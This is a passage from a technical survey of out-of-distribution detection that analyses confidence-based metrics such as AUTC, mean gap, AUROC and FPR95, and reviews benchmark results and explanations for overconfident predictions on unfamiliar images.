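AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, takes this into account by averaging the errors over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate *A*(*t*) and the miss rate 1 − *D*(*t*), each plotted against the cutoff *t*.

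$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left[A(t) + 1 - D(t)\right]dt$$

This average depends only on the mean gap. (The derivation is our own, not theirs.) An ID input with confidence *x* causes a false alarm at every cutoff above *x*, which is a stretch of length 1 − *x*. An OOD input with confidence *y* gets through at every cutoff up to *y*, a stretch of length *y*. Averaging over the inputs in each group gives

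$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{(1 - \text{mean ID confidence}) + \text{mean OOD confidence}}{2} = \frac{1 - \text{mean gap}}{2}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is therefore the mean gap on a different scale, and it has the same weaknesses. The touching pair has an AUTC of 0.45 and the mixed pair 0.35, so AUTC also ranks these two in the wrong order.

The two metrics can also disagree about real detectors, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found when they tested several methods with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. The methods included ODIN and SNGP, which changes how the classifier is trained.

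### What the mean gap guarantees

A large mean gap guarantees some separation. The gap equals the area between the curves *D*(*t*) and *A*(*t*). No confidence is below 1/*K*, so this area lies between *t* = 1/*K* and *t* = 1.

$$\text{mean gap} = \int_{1/K}^{1} \left[D(t) - A(t)\right]dt$$

The average height of *D* − *A* over that range is the gap divided by the range's length, 1 − 1/*K*. At least one cutoff must reach the average, and *D* − *A* can never exceed TV, so

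$$\text{TV} \ge \frac{\text{mean gap}}{1 - 1/K}.$$

With ten classes, a mean gap of 0.20 implies a TV of at least 0.20/0.9 = 0.22. A plain cutoff can then classify equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs with at least 61% accuracy. The bound is exact when every confidence is either 1/*K* or 1.

The same bound on TV follows from the theorem of Fu and colleagues, whose limit on the overlap also depends on the largest distance of any point from zero. In this example, applying that part of their formula directly to the confidences guarantees only that TV is at least 0.10. Subtracting the midpoint of the range from every score first raises the guarantee to 0.22 without changing the gap or the overlap.

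Detection can be perfect however small the mean gap is. If every ID input had confidence 0.501 and every OOD input had confidence 0.500, the gap would be 0.001, but the two groups would be perfectly separated.

A sizeable gap does not guarantee a good AUROC either. Suppose that every ID input has confidence 0.90, while 70% of OOD inputs have 0.95 and the other 30% have 0.15. The average OOD confidence is 0.71, so the gap is 0.19, entirely because of the minority with very low scores. But most OOD inputs have higher confidence than any ID input, so the AUROC is 0.30, worse than random.

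A developer can improve AUTC by discarding information. If they replace every confidence with 0 or 1, depending on which side of the best cutoff it falls, the mean gap becomes the largest value of *D* − *A*. The old gap was at most the average of *D* − *A* over all cutoffs, so AUTC cannot get worse and usually gets better. The AUROC of the new score is (1 + *D* − *A*)/2, so AUROC and AUTC add to 1 for any yes/no score.

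Published results fit this. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise five African animals, such as lions and rhinos, and tested them with other species, such as zebras and giraffes. One of their detectors accepts an image only if two ways of predicting the species agree. With features from a network trained on ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 0.693 and an AUTC of 0.306. The two metrics add up to 1, to within 0.001, for all eight combinations of their two yes/no detectors and four pretrained networks.

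Muthivhi and colleagues also tried a graded version of the same detector, which scores how closely the two predictions agree. Its AUROC was better, at 0.801, but its AUTC was worse, at 0.408. They interpret the yes/no version's low AUTC as a sign that it works well across many thresholds. But that version gives the same answers at almost any threshold because it has only one setting, so an operator could not reduce false alarms by moving the cutoff.

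### Rescaling the scores

If a developer replaces each confidence with its logarithm, the inputs stay in the same order, so a cutoff of log 0.6 flags exactly the inputs that a cutoff of 0.6 flagged before. The developer can still achieve the same detection and false alarm rates, so AUROC and FPR95 don't change.

The exact overlap doesn't change either. Taking logarithms stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, in the same way for both groups. Where it doubles the width of an interval, it halves the height of both curves, so the shared area stays the same. *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* (Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho, 2025) proves this for any strictly increasing, differentiable transformation. The underlap coefficient, designed for comparing three or more groups of patients, equals 2 − overlap when there are two groups.

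The mean gap depends on the scale, and changing the scale can reverse a comparison between detectors. In the next table, each detector gives one score to all ID inputs and another to all OOD inputs, so both detectors separate the groups perfectly. The logarithmic score is log<sub>10</sub>(confidence) + 1, which also runs from 0 to 1 when there are ten classes.

| Detector | ID confidence | OOD confidence | Mean gap | AUTC | Mean gap, log score | AUTC, log score |
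|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

P has the better AUTC on the original scale and Q on the logarithmic scale, although the change of scale doesn't affect either detector's decisions.

Many OOD scores, such as raw logits, do not lie between 0 and 1. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* rescales the scores before computing AUTC, so that the lowest in the test becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. AUTC therefore depends on the two most extreme inputs. If the scores run from 0.5 to 1.0 with a mean gap of 0.10, rescaling doubles the gap to 0.20 and AUTC is 0.40. Adding one image with a score of 0.1 to a large test set would hardly change the averages, but it would widen the range to 0.9 and raise AUTC to 0.44. AUTC values from two tests are comparable only if both tests put the scores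 on the same scale.

### Temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling, which ODIN uses, divides the logits by a constant, the temperature *T*. This can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, but only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing by *T* keeps those differences in order.

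*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes.

| Image | Class probabilities at *T* = 1, highest first | Confidence at *T* = 0.3 | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.38, 0.30, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

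Image B has the highest confidence at the low temperature and the lowest at the high temperature. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the lead over the second-placed class, and B's top class is twice as probable as any other. At high temperatures, confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{K\,T},$$

where *z*<sub>max</sub> is the largest logit and *z̄* is the average of all the logits. The top logit's lead over the average now decides the order, and B's lead is the smallest.

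How much this matters in practice varies. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that refuse to answer when confidence is low. They give a three-class example in which a temperature of 3 reverses the confidence ranking of two inputs, yet they conclude from their experiments that temperature scaling improves calibration but does little to improve the ranking.

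Other researchers found larger effects. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC of confidence from 0.841 to 0.789, but that experiment separated right predictions from wrong ones, not ID inputs from OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026), the AUROC for OOD detection rose from 0.830 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.882 at temperatures of 10 and above.

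A confidence computed at another temperature is therefore best treated as a new score, with its own histograms and overlap. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), for example, reports results before and after scaling separately.

High temperatures also shrink the mean gap, whether or not they change the ranking. Suppose there are ten classes, and the top logit exceeds the mean of all ten logits (*z*<sub>max</sub> − *z̄*) by an average of 10 for ID inputs and 6 for OOD inputs. At a temperature of 1,000, the mean gap is about 4/(10 × 1,000) = 0.0004. Unless someone rescales the scores, AUTC is then almost exactly 0.5, even if every ID input still has higher confidence than every OOD input.

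### Room for the cutoff

There is still a good case for a wide gap. A developer usually has to set the cutoff before knowing which OOD inputs will arrive, and the confidences of familiar inputs may change after deployment.

A developer who has only ID data, with confidences spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.0, could set a cutoff of 0.905, which accepts 95% of these inputs. This cutoff catches every OOD input in both the touching pair and the distant pair, so the touching pair's narrow separation does no harm at first. But if a new camera lowers every ID confidence by 0.05, the same cutoff flags 55% of ID inputs.

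A more cautious developer might set the cutoff at 0.8 to allow for such changes. That cutoff would cause no false alarms even with the new camera. It still catches every OOD input in the distant pair, but it catches none in the touching pair, where all the OOD confidences lie between 0.8 and 0.9.

The OOD inputs may change too. If their confidences are 0.1 higher than in the developer's tests, the OOD histogram of the touching pair exactly matches the ID histogram, and TV falls from 1 to 0. The distant pair remains perfectly separated.

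*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, raises the same concern about detectors in use. Some detectors rank normal and anomalous situations well when comparing scores from the same moment in an episode, but their scores are slow to cross the fixed threshold that would raise an alarm. The benchmark therefore reports AUROC, false alarms and detection delay.

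These are all reasons to want empty space between the histograms, but the mean gap measures that space poorly. A developer can instead measure the range of cutoffs that keep both error rates below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5% on each, the range runs from 0.295 to 0.905 for the distant pair, but only from 0.895 to 0.905 for the touching pair. No cutoff meets both limits for the mixed pair, even though its mean gap is 0.30. Like the mean gap, the width of this range depends on the scale of the scores, so it is useful only for comparing detectors on the same scale.

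### Errors from sampling and binning

So far, the distributions have been known exactly. With real data, researchers must estimate the overlap from a limited sample, and many still judge it by eye, as *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does with plots for ten datasets.

Small samples make two groups look more different than they are. *Testing Data Binnings* (2020) gives the total variation distance (TV) between two histograms as half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each bin.

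$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose both groups of 100 images have scores drawn from the same distribution, spread evenly over 50 bins. The true TV is then 0. Each bin should receive two images from each group, but by chance the two counts differ by about 1.53 on average. Over 50 bins, this gives an apparent TV of about ½ × 50 × 1.53/100 = 0.38. A reader who sees an overlap of only 0.62 might conclude that the detector works moderately well.

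The next table gives the average apparent TV for other sample sizes and numbers of bins, again for two groups with no real difference.

| Images per group | 10 bins | 50 bins | 200 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

When each bin is expected to hold at least a few images, the error is roughly √(*B*/(π*n*)), for *B* bins and *n* images per group. Halving the error requires four times as many images or a quarter as many bins. The error is smaller when the groups really differ, because random variation rarely reverses a large difference within a bin.

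Using fewer bins means using wider ones, which make a histogram less variable but more biased, as *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) explains. The touching pair is an extreme example of this bias. With bins of width 0.1 starting at 0, its ID and OOD inputs fall in different bins, and the plot shows no overlap. With bins of width 0.2, they all fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, and the plot shows complete overlap.

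The position of the bins also matters. Ten equal bins between 0.1 and 1.0, the full range for ten classes, have an edge at 0.91 instead of 0.90, which makes the touching pair appear to overlap by 0.10. Researchers should therefore use the same bin edges for both groups and for every detector they compare. Plotting software that fits the axis to each dataset separately can make similar histograms look different. A fixed vertical axis also helps, but it should not be logarithmic, because areas on a logarithmic plot don't represent shares of the inputs. Redrawing the plot with half and twice as many bins is a useful check on how much the overlap depends on the binning.

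AUROC and the mean gap can be calculated directly from the individual scores, without bins. *A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient* (2022) also estimates the overlap without bins, using the share of each group below every possible score. It then uses the estimate to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

The mean gap is particularly easy to estimate, which makes its lower bound on TV more useful. Suppose each group has 100 images and a standard deviation in confidence of 0.2, and the observed gap is 0.20. The standard error of the gap is about 0.028. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.144, so with ten classes TV is very probably at least 0.144/0.9 = 0.16. A 50-bin histogram of the same 200 images could not support this conclusion without a further check.

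One such check is to shuffle the labels. The researcher pools the 200 scores, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and computes the apparent TV with the original bins. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of TV values that random labels produce. If the real labels give 0.40 and the shuffled labels usually give between 0.33 and 0.43, the histograms provide no good evidence of a difference.

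The bootstrap instead estimates how much a result would vary with new samples. It repeatedly draws images with replacement from each group separately and recomputes the result each time. *Estimation of Matusita Overlapping Coefficient for Pair Normal Distributions* (2022) describes earlier work that used it to put confidence intervals around measures of overlap. The bootstrap works well for the mean gap, but for a finely binned TV it adds more sampling noise to that already in the original samples. In the example with 50 bins and no real difference, the apparent TV rises from about 0.38 in the original samples to about 0.5 in the resampled ones, so a simple bootstrap interval could lie entirely above the true value of 0.

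## Benchmark experiments: how far confidence separates the two groups

The first widely cited results with trained networks already show that average confidence is a poor guide to detection.

### The 2016 baseline experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers for images, text and speech, with no changes to help them detect unfamiliar inputs. They tested each classifier on its usual test set and on inputs from other sources, then compared its confidence on the two groups. For the image classifiers, the other inputs were photographs of scenes, letters in various typefaces, and random noise. For text, they left some topics out of training and used them as OOD inputs.

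Their tables give the AUROC and the average confidence on OOD inputs but omit the average confidence on ID inputs, so the mean gap cannot be calculated. But because confidence never exceeds 1, the gap is at most one minus the average OOD confidence. The overlap is at most √(2(1 − AUROC)), by the formula derived earlier.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Average OOD confidence | Mean gap, at most | AUROC | Overlap, at most |
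|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | scene photographs | 72% | 0.28 | 95% | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.23 | 97% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.23 | 88% | 0.49 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 0.35 | 75% | 0.71 |
| newswire | weblogs | 93% | 0.07 | 61% | 0.88 |

The two CIFAR networks gave noise the same average confidence, 77%, but the CIFAR-10 network detected it much better. The CIFAR-100 network probably gave its own test images lower confidence, since it chose among 100 classes and misclassified 21% of the images, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST network gave noise an average confidence of 91%, but its AUROC was still 90%, so most digits must have received even higher confidence.

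The two CIFAR-10 rows can be compared more directly because they use the same classifier and ID images, so the missing ID average is the same in both. The mean gap must therefore be 0.05 larger for scenes than for noise, although the AUROC is lower for scenes. This real network shows the same kind of reversal as the simulated detectors. The reversal could happen if the confidences of scenes were more spread out, with some very low and others as high as those of ID images, but the published averages cannot confirm this.

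The newswire classifier labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained it on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on blogs, which they describe as unusually close to the training data. Blogs use the same parts of speech, so this is covariate shift. The AUROC was 61% for blogs and 80% for tweets, whose style differs more from a newspaper's.

### Scores meant to widen the separation

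ODIN was an early attempt to improve on this baseline. It computes confidence at a temperature *T*, changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this confidence, and then scores the changed image *x̃*.

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x)\big)$$

The change tends to raise scores more for ID images than for OOD images. Liang and colleagues reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data.

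Later benchmarks were less favourable to ODIN. *RankOOD* (2025) compares detectors for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On near OOD datasets, the average FPR95 is 54.8% for plain confidence and 66.8% for ODIN. On far OOD datasets, ODIN is slightly better, with 34.2% against 35.4%. These figures probably follow the OpenOOD convention, in which FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

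The maximum logit score, which Hendrycks and other colleagues proposed in 2019, skips the softmax and uses the largest logit directly.

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x)$$

Confidence may work poorly for classifiers with many similar classes. If a dog could belong to either of two similar breeds, the network may split the probability between them, which gives a familiar image low confidence. Suppose there are three classes and the dog's logits are 10, 10 and 0. Its confidence is 0.50. An unfamiliar image with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, so confidence wrongly ranks it as more familiar than the dog. The maximum logit ranks the two images correctly, since it is 10 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar image.

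The energy score, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2020, combines all the logits. With its sign chosen so that familiar inputs score higher, and a temperature of 1, it is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i(x)}.$$

In the same example, the dog scores 10.7 and the unfamiliar image 3.1. The three scores are closely related, because taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

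$$\log(\text{confidence}) = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}.$$

Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. The other two scores also depend on the overall level, which helps only if familiar inputs have higher logits than unfamiliar ones.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested these scores on 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets. For a widely used version of ResNet-50, replacing confidence with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 81.1% to 83.9%. For ConvNeXtV2-B, a newer and more accurate network, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 38.7% to 28.6%.

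But these gains were not consistent across classifiers. The maximum logit had a higher average AUROC than confidence for six of the 11 classifiers, and energy had a higher one than confidence for only five. For a second public version of ResNet-50, energy had an AUROC of 52.5%, hardly better than chance, while confidence had 77.5%. A developer who switched to energy because of results on the first version would have been almost unable to detect OOD inputs with the second.

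The comparison also depends on the metric. For DeiT3, another of the 11 networks, energy lowered the AUROC, which measures how well the images are ranked overall, from 81.5% to 75.5%. But it slightly improved the FPR95, which measures performance at a single cutoff, from 58.8% to 56.2%.

### Near and far OOD in recent benchmarks

Lee and Kang's results, averaged over all 11 classifiers, show how well confidence separated in-distribution from OOD images in late 2026. The near OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain classes similar to those of ImageNet. The far OOD datasets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). The last row gives the results for VarRatio, a score Lee and Kang designed as a reference. It measures how far an image's internal features are from the average features of each class and requires no OOD data.

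| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
| Maximum logit | 75.5% | 70.8% | 84.4% | 50.3% |
| Energy | 71.7% | 73.3% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

A confidence cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts almost three-quarters of near OOD images and more than half of far ones. VarRatio is much better on far OOD, so the networks' features contain information about unfamiliar images that confidence doesn't capture. Confidence also works better with better networks, with an FPR95 of 54% on near OOD and 29% on far OOD for ConvNeXtV2-B, compared with 85% and 68% for the small ResNet-18.

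Far OOD data is sometimes harder to detect than near OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the near datasets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far datasets are handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and scenes. With one of Lee and Kang's networks, WRN-28-10, the AUROC of confidence averages 82.0% on the near datasets and 76.9% on the far ones. Confidence separates CIFAR-100 photographs from handwritten digits less well than from other photographs. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with averages of 80.3% for near OOD and 77.8% for far. On ImageNet, by contrast, far OOD is easier, partly because of how the benchmark's creators sorted the datasets.

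Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied how the best score depends on the network and the degree of shift. For each of four sets of ID classes, they trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already been trained on a large dataset. They used a separate image model, CLIP, to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their similarity to the ID data.

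Confidence was among the best scores for detecting misclassified ID images, but other scores were usually better at detecting OOD inputs. With the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit were among the best for near OOD, while scores based on distances between features did better for mid and far OOD. With the transformer, the most consistent scores were based on gradients or on how well a simplified version of the features could reconstruct the originals.

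Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores by how many errors remain as a system accepts more inputs, instead of by AUROC, so their results show which scores are better but not how well confidence separates the two groups. They also compared OOD images only with ID images that the network had classified correctly. This should make confidence look better, because misclassified ID images tend to have low confidence and would otherwise count as false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept such images in their tests on photographs and digits.

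### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of objects and scenes, but many classifiers in use process only one kind of image. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested eight such cases, including colon tissue, satellite images, food and yoga poses. For each, they withheld about a third of the classes from training and used them as near OOD. For far OOD, they used other kinds of images, such as digits, street numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

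FPR95 in the table below treats OOD as the positive class, so it is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. DINOv2 is a network that learned general features from a large and varied image collection. The "fine-tuned" version was trained further on the single-domain data, while the "unchanged" version keeps its original features.

| Network and score | False alarms, near OOD | False alarms, far OOD |
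|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, confidence | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, confidence | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50, feature distance | 70.1% | 25.6% |
| DINOv2 unchanged, feature distance | 81.2% | 1.1% |

To catch 95% of far OOD images, a system using confidence would have to reject half of the images it was built for, even though a person could easily tell a street number from colon tissue. The last row shows that suitable features separate the far images easily, but the same features do worst on the withheld classes, which look much like the training data.

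Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness to training that discards features shared by all the known classes. When they trained ResNet-50 to keep more of DINOv2's general features, the false alarm rate of confidence-based detection fell to 66.7% on near OOD and 42.2% on far OOD. They still consider near OOD detection largely unsolved for this kind of classifier.

### Fourteen ImageNet models and a language test

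*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 ImageNet models, from ResNet-18 to a very large version of DINOv2. It used ImageNet-OOD as the near-OOD dataset, and Textures and iNaturalist as the farther ones. Averaged over all models and datasets, confidence had an FPR95 of 66.5%. The maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities also averaged more than 60%.

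Larger models did better but still missed many out-of-distribution images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of confidence was 83% for ResNet-18 and 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. On Textures, the figures were 71% and 48%. Li and colleagues argue that confidence scores measure doubt about which known class is right, rather than whether an input belongs to any of them.

Another experiment used BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI. Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of ID examples. The OOD data came from SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, and QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

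On SNLI, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores. Accepting 95% of inputs at random would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the scores were no better than chance at that cutoff. For QNLI, Li and colleagues write that FPR95 was above 92%, but their table gives 82.6% for confidence and between 82.7% and 88.4% for the other scores, which would make detection poor but better than chance.

SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so it contains no new classes. A user who wants the model to handle image captions would want it to accept most of these examples, as long as it answers them correctly. The result shows that confidence cannot detect this change of source, but it doesn't measure how often the model would answer the new examples wrongly if it accepted them.

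### How the choice of OOD dataset affects the result

The result can depend heavily on the OOD dataset. With ConvNeXtV2-B, the FPR95 of confidence is 11% on iNaturalist and 62% on SSB-hard, although the classifier, score and ID images are the same in both tests. A paper that plotted only iNaturalist would therefore make confidence look much better at detecting OOD images than one that plotted only SSB-hard.

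This difference is too large to be sampling error. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that, with the cutoff fixed, the standard error of FPR95 measured on *n* OOD images is at most 1/(2√*n*). For the 655 images in their own dataset, this bound is 1.95 percentage points. They also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger datasets they studied, and the average FPR95 of the subsets stayed within 0.13 points of the full result. Adding more images from the same source makes the estimate for that source more precise but gives no information about other sources.

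Their dataset is an especially hard test. It consists of ImageNet validation images that were originally labelled as a known class but show something else, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. Across eight classifiers, confidence had an FPR95 between 70.5% and 85.8%, and none of the 21 scores they tried on these classifiers got below 64.4%. A system in use might rarely receive such images, because the people who labelled ImageNet had mistaken each one for a known class.

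Comparing the best score for each dataset can also be misleading. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one strong classifier, EVA02-L, on 11 popular OOD datasets and found that seven different scores each came first on at least one dataset. To choose the best score, a developer would need to know in advance which OOD inputs the classifier would receive.

Some detectors use OOD images for fitting, which makes the choice of dataset matter even more. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to the internal features of networks trained on CIFAR-100. When they fitted it on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, its average AUROC was 94.5%. When they instead fitted it on the other OOD datasets, the AUROC fell to 74.7%. VarRatio, which uses no OOD images for fitting, reached 80.8%. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets, so it worked less well on new ones.

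Not all tuning inflates the reported AUROC. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as many researchers do, the reported AUROC was essentially the same as the AUROC on unseen OOD datasets. Confidence needs no fitting to OOD data, so tuning cannot inflate its results, but they still depend on which datasets the benchmark includes.

### A new cutoff for each dataset

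Some benchmarks also reset the cutoff for each OOD dataset, which is necessary when FPR95 is defined as the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate.

Suppose 80% of the ID confidences are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.0 and 20% from 0.5 to 0.9, as in the mixed pair. One OOD dataset has confidences spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, and another from 0.2 to 1.0.

| OOD confidence | Cutoff that catches 95% | False alarm rate | Detection rate at a fixed cutoff of 0.58 |
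|---|---|---|---|
| even, 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.58 | 4% | 95% |
| even, 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.96 | 68% | 47.5% |

A benchmark that sets a separate cutoff for each OOD dataset could report that the detector catches 95% of the inputs in each, with an average false alarm rate of 36%. A deployed system has to use one cutoff for both. At 0.58 it would miss more than half of the second dataset, and at 0.96 it would flag 68% of ID inputs, regardless of which kind of OOD input it encountered.

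Published results can also differ because of the two definitions of FPR95. For confidence with ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, Lee and Kang report an AUROC of 72.08% and an FPR95 of 85.0%. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* has almost the same AUROC, 72.09%, but an FPR95 of 74.5%. The most likely explanation is that the two papers define FPR95 differently.

### Known objects in OOD datasets

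Some images labelled as OOD contain objects that the classifier was trained to recognise. The network may rightly give them high confidence, but accepting them counts as an error in the benchmark. They also add to the high-confidence end of the OOD histogram, so the overlap looks larger than it would with only unfamiliar images.

*In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, audited 11 popular OOD datasets for ImageNet. It took 400 images from each and removed those containing an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This left 2,715 of the 4,400 images, so 38% had contained a known object. Rozumnyi and colleagues later tested EVA02-L on the full datasets and the cleaned samples. Each FPR95 value below is for whichever of their 21 scores did best, which was seldom confidence or another score computed from the logits.

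| OOD dataset | Sampled images with a known object | Best FPR95, full dataset | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 8% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 28% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 48% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 62% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-easy | 62% | 30.0% | 7.3% |

Cleaning reduced the average FPR95 across all 11 datasets from 22.6% to 12.2%, so almost half of the apparent errors came from images that arguably did not belong in the test. Contamination also affects comparisons between datasets. Before cleaning, Places has a much higher FPR95 than OpenImage-O, but most of that difference disappears after cleaning.

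The detector rejects many Textures images that contain a known object. The same score was best on both versions of the dataset, so its two results can be compared directly. If FPR95 is 9.7% on the cleaned 72% of images and 21.2% on the whole dataset, the detector must accept about half of the other 28%, which contain a known object. It accepts 95% of ordinary ID images. One possible reason for the difference is that the object is small or only partly visible in a picture chosen for its texture.

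NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were designed to avoid this problem. Every image in both datasets was inspected for known objects, which left 5,879 images in NINCO and 31,802 in ImageNet-OOD. Confidence still does badly on them, with an average FPR95 of 68% on NINCO in Lee and Kang's tests and between 56% and 83% on ImageNet-OOD for the models that Li and colleagues tested. Contamination therefore makes some published results look worse than they should, but it does not explain most of the overlap between ID and near OOD images.

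The ID data contain errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues found their 655 OOD images among the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, which most of these benchmarks use as ID data. When a detector correctly flags one of these images as OOD, the benchmark counts a false alarm. But this has little effect on FPR95. At a cutoff that accepts 95% of the validation set, a detector flags 2,500 images. Confidence would flag about 90 to 190 of the 655, depending on the classifier, so at least 92% of the flagged images would come from the rest of the validation set.

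## Diagnostic experiments: why unfamiliar inputs get high confidence

Some images in OOD benchmarks get high confidence because they contain a known object, but many other high-confidence images are unfamiliar. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the high confidence on unfamiliar images and have tried to estimate how much each one matters.

### Scaling up the input

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. It proves that, for almost any input *x*, the network's confidence on α*x* tends to 1 as the factor α grows.

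The theorem applies to networks that combine fully connected, convolutional or residual layers with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It also requires that inputs can be arbitrarily large.

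As α grows, the input crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one. There, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between one class's logit and all the others keeps growing.

Suppose there are two classes, and in the last region the first class's logit exceeds the second's by 0.5α − 1. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e<sup>−(0.5α − 1)</sup>).

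| Factor α | Lead of the first class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 |

Temperature scaling only delays this. At a temperature of 10, confidence still reaches 0.9999, but at a factor of 182 instead of 20. The problem depends on the type of network, though. Hein and colleagues also proved that in radial basis function networks, where each training example influences only nearby inputs, confidence falls towards 1/*K* far from the training data.

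Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test whether the effect persists within this limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. For each of their four training datasets, the network's confidence was still above 95% on more than 98% of the clipped images.

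Some valid images therefore get very high confidence despite having no recognisable content, but these ones are unusual. At a factor of 8, clipping leaves about seven-eighths of the pixel values at their maximum, so the result is weak evidence of how a network treats an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence to noise, the share of clipped images above 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

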